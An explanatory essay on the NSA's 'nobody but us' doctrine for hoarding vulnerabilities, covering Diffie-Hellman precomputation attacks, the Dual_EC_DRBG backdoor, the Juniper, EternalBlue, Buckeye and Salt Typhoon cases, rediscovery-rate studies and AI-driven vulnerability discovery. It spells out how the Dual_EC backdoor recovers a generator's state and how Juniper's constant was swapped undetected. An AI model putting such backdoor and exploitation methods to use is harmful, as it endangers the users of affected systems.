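# The NSA's "Nobody But Us" Doctrine and the Assumption of Exclusive Access to Powerful AI

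## What the NSA meant by "nobody but us"

"Nobody but us" (NOBUS) is the US National Security Agency's (NSA) judgement that only it, or the United States and its partners, can use a given flaw or means of access in computer and communication systems. The NSA has two jobs that can conflict: intercepting foreign communications, known as signals intelligence, and helping to protect American ones. When it finds a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do) in widely used software, repairing the flaw ends the spying that relies on it, while leaving it open exposes people at home. If nobody else can use the flaw, leaving it open poses little risk. Developers and governments now face a similar question about powerful AI models: how long a capability will stay limited to the people they chose to give it to.

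### From separate machines to shared software

For most of the history of signals intelligence, the two jobs did not conflict. Ben Buchanan's 2017 Hoover Institution paper, *Nobody But Us*, illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War, Germany's Enigma and the United States' SIGABA. Both used electrically driven rotors, and both were closely guarded. American troops had orders to destroy a SIGABA before the enemy could take it. The Allies captured an Enigma, which helped them read German traffic. This did not put American messages at risk, because American forces did not send their own secrets through Enigma.

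That separation is mostly gone. Governments worldwide run the same operating systems, and an adversary's army may use Windows just as much of the US government does. A criminal group may protect its messages with the Signal encryption protocol, which WhatsApp's billion users also rely on. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2014), concludes that because everyone uses the same software, "fixing us means fixing them", and leaving an adversary's systems vulnerable leaves American ones vulnerable too.

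The doctrine is an attempt to escape that choice. As Buchanan describes it, the United States tries to secure communications against every kind of interception except those "so complex, hard, or inaccessible that only the United States uses them". The NSA sometimes used the term, but often the idea was only implicit in how parts of the agency worked. Adversaries could know a fair amount about American methods as long as they could not match them. Buchanan also notes the difficulty of establishing that another country is unable to develop the same method.

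### Hayden's test

Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, described the judgement publicly in 2013, in remarks that Buchanan quotes. He said the agency looks at a vulnerability differently if using it takes "substantial computational power or substantial other attributes" even for someone who knows about it. The agency then has to ask who else could do it. His example was an encryption weakness that still requires "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". He said the NSA has no ethical or legal duty to try to patch such a flaw, and may try to exploit it to keep Americans safe.

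This test is strict because a method passes only if an adversary who knows about the flaw would still lack something needed to exploit it. The methods people have called NOBUS depend on four kinds of exclusivity (resources, position, a secret key, and secrecy), and not all of the methods pass.

**Resources.** The closest public match to Hayden's basement concerns Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Both computers do their arithmetic with a large public prime, *p*. To find the key, an eavesdropper has to solve a hard problem called the discrete logarithm, which means finding *a* from *g*, *p* and *g*^*a* mod *p*. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, showed that this is much easier when many computers share a prime. The best known attack has four stages, and the first three,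 which take most of the computation, depend only on the prime. An attacker can do them once and then break each conversation that uses that prime with little further computation. The paper demonstrated this for a small, 512-bit prime, where a week of preparation made it possible to recover an individual key in about a minute.

Primes of 1024 bits were common at the time, and cracking one was far beyond a university's means. Princeton CITP's *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (2015), a blog post by J. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, who co-wrote the paper, estimated that a machine able to crack one such prime a year would cost a few hundred million dollars. Each cracked prime would expose many systems, because software makers had built the same few primes into their products. Adrian and colleagues found that one prime would open 66% of virtual private networks of the common IPsec type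 and 26% of servers that use SSH, a protocol for remote login. Another would open the traffic of 18% of popular encrypted websites.

Nobody outside the agency knows whether the NSA built the machine. Halderman and Heninger argued that this explanation fits the leaked technical details better than any other, and that an agency with a yearly budget of about $10 billion could afford it. They added that other large governments could do the same. "Nobody but us" here includes any state with several hundred million dollars and the right mathematicians, and more than one state has both.

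Some access depends on where a country is and who is subject to its laws. Much of the world's data crosses the territory of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One leaked NSA estimate was that about 90% of internet traffic crossed the United States. Most traffic between South American countries ran through Miami. Buchanan counts taps on the cables that carry this traffic as a NOBUS capability, along with PRISM, a programme in which the NSA legally compels American companies to hand over emails and other data on chosen targets. In 2012 the President's daily intelligence briefing reportedly cited material from PRISM 1,477 times.

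A foreign intelligence service that learns all about PRISM still cannot serve an American legal order on Google, so an advantage based on position easily passes Hayden's test. But that advantage can lose its value when companies encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The companies then have much less to hand over, and someone tapping a cable cannot read the messages it carries.

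A backdoor, a hidden way in that someone places on purpose, can be designed so that only someone with a secret key can use it. The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers.

### How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. Computers usually make them by taking a little true randomness and stretching it with an algorithm. The algorithm keeps a hidden number, its internal state, and derives each output from that state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

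Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the attack, which for the version with 256-bit numbers runs as follows:

1. The generator holds a secret state *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s*, takes one coordinate of the resulting point, drops 16 of its 256 bits and gives out the rest as random output.
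2. It also multiplies *P* by *s*. One coordinate of that point becomes the next state.
3. Suppose that whoever chose the constants kept a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. This person sees one block of output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and so recovers the point *sQ*.
4. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the generator's next state. The holder of *d* can now predict all later output, including numbers meant to serve as secret keys.

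The attacker needs some output to start from, and internet protocols supply it, since they send certain random values in the open.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They substituted their own constant, so they knew the secret relation, and in every trial 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. In their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they said explicitly that they were not accusing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US body that had issued the standard, of planting anything. They did not know how its designer had chosen *Q*, so they could not tell whether the designer knew the secret number.

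Stronger evidence came in 2013 from the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the standard advised against using constants other than the NSA's, and products that used others could not get government certification. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said he had asked for the generator to go into the standard for the agency's own use, expecting that "nobody else is gonna use it, because it looks ugly, it's really slow". Bernstein and colleagues say they know of no public comment from the NSA on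 the certification rule or the payment.

Dual_EC_DRBG partly passes Hayden's test. Shumow and Ferguson publicly described how the backdoor would work, but others still could not use it, because finding *d* from *P* and *Q* requires solving the problem that the curve's security depends on. However, someone could steal *d*. An intruder who can alter a product's code can also replace *Q* with one whose matching secret they know, as an unknown party did with Juniper Networks firewalls.

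### Secrecy alone

The remaining ground is secrecy. The usual example is the zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about it. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days by Schneier's count and at least five by Buchanan's. The NSA looks for such flaws itself and also buys them, though a bought flaw is hard to describe as "nobody but us" because the seller knows about it too.

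Zero-days of this kind fail Hayden's test as he worded it. The NSA has exclusive use of such a flaw only while others don't know about it. Once an adversary finds out, a competent programmer can write an exploit, the code that makes use of the flaw, without acres of supercomputers.

The label still came to cover them. Buchanan reads Hayden's remarks as including flaws that the agency "thinks it alone will discover or can exploit", and the word "discover" allows a much weaker standard. In 2014, Schneier described the practice as holding back flaws that nobody else could find. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) called the evaluation "prone to both hubris and optimism" and reported that many security experts doubted that Americans had any unique ability to find flaws. The agency kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for a reported five years. Buchanan calls this a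 bet that the exploit would stay secret and that no adversary would find the flaw independently.

The two standards require different evidence. The NSA has to estimate a rival's computers, money and legal reach to judge whether the rival could use a known flaw, and these change slowly and leave traces. Judging whether a rival will find an unknown flaw requires predicting the work of every capable researcher in the world, and a rival who finds one has good reason to keep quiet.

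### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). In Washington, "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The process grew out of a 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity, and the agencies secretly agreed on its first written version in 2010.

The NSA's practice of keeping vulnerabilities secret became a public matter after the Snowden leaks. President Obama's review group recommended keeping them only rarely and briefly. Early in 2014 the administration announced that the NSA must disclose flaws in common software, with an exception for "a clear national security or law enforcement" use. That April, Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions that officials ask. Some of them, according to *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable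 to Cyberattacks* (Schneier, 2017), concern the harm from leaving a flaw open, such as how far critical infrastructure depends on the affected system. Officials also ask how badly the government needs the intelligence, how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it.

In November 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Its members come from the intelligence and defence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The charter's criteria include the likelihood that hostile actors will "discover or acquire" knowledge of the vulnerability, wording that allows for theft and purchase as well as independent research.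 The criteria do not make exclusivity a condition for keeping a flaw. The board weighs the chance of discovery against the other considerations, so it may keep a flaw that it expects others to find eventually.

It is hard to tell how often it does so. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities it found. Schneier replied that the other 9% could be one flaw or a thousand, and that the agency can raise the percentage without losing anything useful by disclosing flaws too awkward to exploit.

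There is a serious case for keeping some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, who held Daniel's post in 2017, defended the practice in a blog post that accompanied the charter. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government may need some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said the proposal to disclose everything was oversimplified, would fail to secure networks and would be dangerous. Schneier, in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, answered that Ledgett had shown only that security involves more than finding and disclosing flaws, which nobody disputes. Joyce had weakened his own argument a year before his blog post, when he ran the NSA's hacking unit, by telling a conference that operations against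 big corporate networks seldom require a zero-day because persistence and stolen passwords usually get an intruder in.

Schneier's position in 2014 was closer to the government's than his later essays suggest. He thought NOBUS was an appropriate general framework, and wanted officials to fix almost all the flaws they found, "but not all, yet". He argued that the value of fixing a flaw depends largely on how many there are. If software contains few, each fix leaves everyone with one fewer to exploit, but if it contains very many, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the Americans find barely hinders China. He believed that flaws were plentiful, but also that some are much easier to find than others, so capable people tend to find the same ones. For example, Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until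 two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

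## Case histories: how exclusive access was lost

Exclusive access can be lost through independent discovery, as with Heartbleed, but most of the best-documented losses happened in other ways. An intruder took over a backdoor in Juniper's firewalls, and someone stole the NSA's EternalBlue exploit and published it. The hacking group Buckeye apparently copied NSA tools from an attack, and the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into telephone companies that maintain systems for lawful wiretaps.

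### Juniper's firewalls

The American company Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which guard a network's connection to the internet and run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links between a company's offices or remote staff. Customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). In October 2008 Juniper added the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. Anyone with the generator's secret key can predict its output, so exclusive access through this backdoor depended on that key.

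Bloomberg, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees, reported that the Pentagon had made using the generator a condition of certain future contracts. Juniper's engineers already knew of the Microsoft researchers' warning about it. In 2016 the company told a security researcher that it had been meeting a "customer requirement", according to a 2020 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. Juniper has never named the customer.

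Juniper used its own constant *Q* instead of the one in the standard. It also meant to pass the generator's output through a second, older generator, which would have hidden the values that the attack needs. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018) reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions and found that this safeguard had never worked. Another routine used the same counter as the loop that ran the second generator and set it past the loop's end point beforehand, so the loop never ran. The 2008 release also lengthened from 20 bytes to 32 the random values that a firewall sends unencrypted when it sets up a VPN connection. The attack needs at least 26 bytes, and they knew of no cryptographic reason to go above 20. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made all these changes. The researchers could not find out how Juniper had generated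 its *Q*, or whether anyone knew the matching secret number.

In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* and had to change only one other thing, the expected answer to a self-test. The swap let whoever held the new secret number read VPN traffic and shut out anyone who had held the old one. The output looked as random as before to everyone else, so no outside test would have revealed the change. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the attack by buying a Juniper firewall, installing their own constant and decrypting its VPN connections from recorded traffic.

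Someone also hid a fixed password in the firewalls' code, giving administrator access to anyone who used it. Bloomberg's sources dated the password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version released in April 2013. The earlier date is more reliable because it comes from the software itself.

Juniper noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but, Bloomberg reported, mistook them for thefts of trade secrets. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, it assured customers that its own constant and the second generator protected them. But the second generator was not running, and Juniper was shipping new firewalls with the intruder's constant. Juniper announced in December 2015 that a code review had found unauthorised code. Its first repair restored the old constant but kept Dual_EC_DRBG, which it agreed to remove only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

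No victim other than Juniper had come to light by 2021, and the company warned customers that they could not tell whether someone had decrypted their traffic. The US military was among the customers potentially exposed, so a backdoor apparently designed by Americans may have helped a rival read American communications.

The rival was probably China, though the public evidence is thin. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the country. Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded it was the Chinese government. Bloomberg, citing two people involved in the investigation and an internal document, named APT 5, a group with links to that government. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

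Juniper's letter also stated that Dual_EC_DRBG had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of the break-in, but the generator made it much easier to do damage afterwards. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a backdoor to a program that has none usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Here the intruder only had to change a constant, without breaking the mathematics that protected Juniper's original secret number or stealing the number.

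In 2018 the NSA told Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not find the document. Former intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now weigh the possible consequences before seeking a backdoor, and arrange for some warning if an adversary finds and manipulates it.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows handled SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network. An attacker could run code on a computer by sending it specially made messages, without the user doing anything. Exclusive access to this method depended entirely on keeping it secret.

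Some NSA staff worried about this from the start. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was Leaked* (2017) quotes *Washington Post* interviews in which former employees said officials had marvelled at the tool's power and at the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some discussed telling Microsoft. Others defended keeping it for the intelligence it could bring in, comparing its use to "fishing with dynamite" and giving it up to "disarmament". Outsiders cannot judge that defence because the intelligence remains classified.

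The NSA kept the flaw for about five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, starting with exploits for network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, and offered more for sale. When the NSA learned that EternalBlue was probably among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers failed to find a buyer and published EternalBlue on 14 April.

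The public still does not know who took the tools. In September 2016, Reuters reported that investigators were pursuing a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them (Fortune, 2016). That could explain the first release, but Schneier (2017) argued in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* that the later files came from inside the agency. Schneier doubted that a foreign government's mole had supplied them, because publishing the files would help the NSA identify the mole. Another possible source was Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken home an enormous quantity of classified material. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining secret information, but there is no public proof that the Shadow Brokers' files came from that collection.

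Current and former officials called the leak catastrophic for the NSA, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. But most of the victims had no connection to the agency.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. The White House counted more than 300,000 infected computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, put the cost in the billions of dollars, while The Independent put it in the hundreds of millions and reported about 230,000 affected computers.

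The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service, which the attackers had not specifically targeted. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 reported no infection but had disruption for other reasons, such as shutting down email and other systems as a precaution. A further 603 organisations were infected, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. The health service recorded 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at 19,494. Hospitals in five areas had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the program from locking more devices.

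The evidence that North Korea was responsible for WannaCry is fairly strong. Researchers found that it shared code with earlier attacks by the Lazarus group, a North Korean hacking team, and early versions had spread through tools only this group used, as reported in The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. Britain publicly blamed North Korea in October 2017, and the United States did in December. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. North Korea called the allegation "absurd".

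NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Its makers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through company networks around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to get their files back, even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and a White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement.

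### Why a patched flaw still did so much damage

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but it protected only the computers that had installed it. Most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and could have been patched. A minority ran Windows XP, which was out of support. The health service's technology body, NHS Digital, sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch, but it could not force them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The National Audit Office said that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations.

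The NSA's secrecy also slowed the response. Its officials warned Microsoft privately but failed to tell the public how serious the flaw was, Goodin reported in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, citing the *Washington Post*. An overworked hospital administrator could easily have mistaken the March patch for a routine update.

NotPetya could infect even patched machines. Once it got into a network through one computer, it collected passwords from that computer's memory and used them to log in to others. An organisation that had patched nearly all its machines could therefore still lose its whole network.

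The NSA's share of the blame depends on what would have happened if it had reported the flaw when it found it. Microsoft could have issued a fix around 2012, when it still supported Windows XP, and most computers would have had it long before 2017. Some hospitals might still have ignored it, but worms need many vulnerable machines to spread quickly. Fortune (2017) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the US military. His comparison leaves out the fact that Microsoft wrote the flawed code.

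The leak could also have come at a worse time. Techdirt asked what would have happened if the group had published the exploits in 2014, before the US government began upgrading its computers, or before Microsoft had a patch. The Shadow Brokers' publicity gave the NSA several months to respond. A thief who kept quiet could have used EternalBlue against computers with no defence.

### Buckeye

At least one other group was already quietly using some of the NSA's tools. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers it calls Buckeye had been using a version of DoublePulsar since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. DoublePulsar is a backdoor that EternalBlue and related exploits install on computers they break into. Buckeye delivered its version with its own tool, which exploited two Windows flaws. Microsoft had no patch for one of them because it did not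 know about the flaw until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

The NSA had relied on secrecy here too. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely built its version from traces of an NSA attack captured in network traffic. It also considered theft from a poorly secured server and a leak by an insider, but found less support for these. If Symantec is right, the agency lost exclusive access by using the tool. An exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, and a target who is recording network traffic can keep a copy.

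The known victims were in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, Vietnam and the Philippines, and included telecommunications companies and research and educational institutions. The hackers' aim was apparently espionage, but what they took is not publicly known.

Symantec named neither government. It attributed the original tools to the "Equation Group", which researchers widely believe to be part of the NSA. Other security companies call Buckeye APT3 and link it to China's Ministry of State Security. The match between the two sets of tools is fairly strong technical evidence, but the explanation of how Buckeye got its version is an inference that nobody has publicly confirmed.

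### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for China, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telecommunications companies and may have reached the systems these companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American carriers to be able to carry out such wiretaps.

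Exclusive access here depended on the government's legal position, since only American authorities can serve an American court order on a carrier. But a foreign intelligence service can get the same information without an order by breaking into the carrier's network.

The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of the story in November 2024. They said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. In their statement, the agencies did not confirm that the hackers had used the wiretap systems themselves, so that claim rests on press reports.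 By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims.

The US government formally blamed China, which denied responsibility, and in January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it said was directly involved. These official actions make the attribution stronger than in the Juniper breach, where the public case depends mainly on anonymous sources. While the companies were still trying to remove the hackers, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging, which also makes lawful wiretaps less useful.

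### Failures that become public and successes that stay secret

A defender of the NSA can object that these cases overrepresent failures. When the agency loses control of a tool, hospitals may shut down and journalists investigate, but the public hears nothing when it uses a flaw for ten years and nobody else finds it. The cases therefore show how exclusive access is lost but not how often, because nobody outside the government knows how many such methods the NSA has held. Even EternalBlue might have been considered a success if the agency had reported the flaw to Microsoft early in 2016, after four years of productive use.

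But secrecy also hides failures. Juniper took about three years to find the intruder's constant, and Symantec's report came three years after Buckeye began using the NSA's tools. The Shadow Brokers were unusual in wanting attention. Other losses probably never became public, though nobody can say how many.

The cases also differ in how much they count against the doctrine. EternalBlue never met Michael Hayden's strict test, because the NSA's exclusive access to it depended on secrecy alone. Attackers from two countries used the exploit within three months of its publication. Buckeye's use of the NSA's tools is also evidence against relying on secrecy, but it provides little evidence about methods that need rare resources.

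Juniper and Salt Typhoon are harder for defenders of the doctrine to dismiss, because neither form of access depended on keeping the method secret. The intruders succeeded by breaking into the companies. Hayden's test covers whether a rival could match an American capability, but not whether a rival could take it over.

There is no public case of a rival matching a capability that depends on resources, such as a machine for cracking the 1024-bit primes used in Diffie-Hellman key exchange. This only weakly supports Hayden's strict version of NOBUS. As Buchanan notes, foreign intelligence agencies keep their supercomputing power secret, and a government that had built such a machine would not announce it. A rival might also avoid building one by stealing the stored results of the one-off computation for a prime.

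## Measurements: how soon others catch up

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, the independent discovery of a vulnerability that someone else already holds in secret. One put the yearly rate at about 6% and the other at about 13%. Neither had access to a government's stockpile, and they counted different things.

### A private collection of exploits

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, obtained data on 207 zero-day exploits from a private group it calls BUSBY. The group's researchers had found or bought the underlying flaws between 2002 and 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports that more than half of these flaws were still not public in March 2016.

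They then divided the 14 years into intervals and calculated what share of the collection other people had found and disclosed in each one. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.76% for one-year intervals. For the whole period as a single interval, the share was 40%. The result therefore depends on how often the holder of a stockpile checks it and removes flaws that have become public.

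*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also estimates how long an exploit lasts, using the 127 with good enough dates. The average was 6.9 years after discovery, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

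An agency would like to know in advance which flaws will last, but Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably marked a long or short life. They compared types of flaw, operating systems, open and closed source code, and types of exploit. They had so few exploits that they could have missed a real difference, but their data doesn't support an official's claim that a particular flaw is too obscure for anyone else to find.

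### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software projects' bug records to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently, and almost all the flaws it included were rated high or critical in severity. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws.

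The first version of the paper, in July 2017, gave a higher range of 15% to 20%, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the Chrome "duplicates" they had counted came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw more than once. They had also applied their rates to the NSA's stockpile, although nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaw it contains. The October revision recounted the Chrome duplicates by hand and dropped the NSA estimate.

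Most duplicate reports arrive soon after the original. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% came within a month. One reason is that the count has to stop when the maker publishes a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. The count therefore doesn't show how many other people would have found the flaw if it had stayed secret.

The records miss even some rediscoveries made before a fix. OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two finders of Heartbleed, so the data leaves out the best-known case of rediscovery.

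### Why the rates differ

The two studies' results differ most over short periods. Within three months, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws a second time, while RAND's figure for 90 days is below 1%.

Much of this probably comes from who was looking, and where. Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pay outsiders to report flaws, and this draws many people to the same code. Some use the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered when Google's fuzzers and an outsider both find it. That is reasonable, since criminals can run fuzzers too, but it favours flaws that fuzzers find easily. BUSBY's people were looking for flaws they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and researchers who publish look for different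 flaws and use different methods.

The two studies also covered different software. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's collection were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, whereas all the projects Herr and colleagues studied were open source. RAND's collection is probably closer to what an intelligence agency holds, but it is small, and outsiders cannot check it because RAND has not published it. Herr and colleagues published their records and code.

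The publicly catalogued flaws in a later RAND study didn't last as long as the 6.9 years found in BUSBY's collection. Flaws in IT infrastructure lasted longest, at about three years on average. A flaw normally enters a public catalogue only after someone has disclosed it, so the average leaves out flaws that are still secret.

The NSA's critics worry most about a hostile service finding the same flaw and telling nobody, which neither 2017 study could observe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's data show how often flaws became public, not how often adversaries found them in secret. That rate may overstate the danger from enemies, since many of the people who make flaws public are harmless researchers, or understate it, since a spy agency that finds a flaw and keeps quiet never appears in the data.

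The Shadow Brokers' leak revealed part of the NSA's actual stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and that the product's maker had then patched it. That would be a rate of 20%, but they warn against relying on it because nobody knows how the five compare with the rest of the NSA's collection.

### From a yearly rate to a stockpile

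A low yearly rate can still produce a large risk over time. If others find a share *p* of flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw stays exclusive for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the chance that others find it in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. If an agency holds *n* flaws for one year, the chance that others find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies both formulas to the published rates.

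| Yearly rate | One flaw lost within five years | At least one of 50 flaws lost within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 95% |
| 10.8% (Chrome) | 44% | 99.7% |
| 12.7% (all four projects) | 49% | 99.9% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 71% | over 99.9% |

The number 50 is only an illustration. It is the low end of the range of 50 to 250 that Herr and Schneier took from a Columbia University estimate of the NSA's stock. They later withdrew that part of their paper.

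At RAND's rate, EternalBlue's five years of secret use were not unusual, since about three in four flaws would stay secret that long. But an agency with 50 such flaws should expect others to find about three every year. The NSA's defenders and critics can therefore both be right, because any particular flaw will probably stay secret for the coming year even though the agency is almost certain to lose some of them.

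The calculation assumes a constant yearly rate, which does not fit RAND's results. If others found 5.7% of flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, and only 8% or 9% would be gone after a year and a half. RAND found an average life of 6.9 years, with a quarter of flaws gone after a year and a half. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly loss of about 13% and a chance of just over half of losing a flaw within five years.

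Part of the explanation may be that 5.76% is a median. The yearly figures varied widely, and a few high ones hardly affect a median. The estimate of average life may also include flaws that were made public by the people who found them. Either way, 25% over five years looks like a low estimate even for RAND's collection.

Extending the other study's rates over five years is even more doubtful, because they come from the short period between a report and a fix. People tend to find the easy flaws first, so the rate could fall over time, but it could also rise as tools improve.

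The formula for 50 flaws also assumes that losses are independent. In practice, one new technique can expose several related flaws at once. Losses would then cluster, and a year without any would be more likely than the table shows, although the average number lost would stay the same.

These figures exclude theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. A thief who copies an agency's tools can take dozens at once, whatever the rediscovery rate. Some losses in the table do no harm, though. If a researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the software's maker, the agency loses its access but everyone else becomes safer.

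### How AI changes the rate

Both studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. AI systems can now do much of that work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. In April alone, Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint. Those figures come from an internal Microsoft presentation described in a ProPublica story, republished by Techdirt.

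More discoveries do not necessarily mean more rediscoveries. That depends on Schneier's question of whether flaws are few or plentiful, which a count of disclosures cannot answer. Overlap may still increase, because a model can search the same code repeatedly with little effort and many people use the same few models, much as bug hunters share fuzzers. If AI only doubled RAND's yearly rediscovery rate, the chance of someone else finding a stockpiled flaw within five years would rise from 25% to about 45%.

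The security company Aisle tested the overlap more directly. It used smaller models, available to anyone, to reproduce findings that Anthropic had published from Mythos. This is evidence that recognising such flaws does not require the most powerful model. But Aisle already knew where the flaws were. Finding them without that knowledge means searching a huge amount of code and sorting a few real flaws from many false alarms, so the test does not show whether the smaller models would have found them first.

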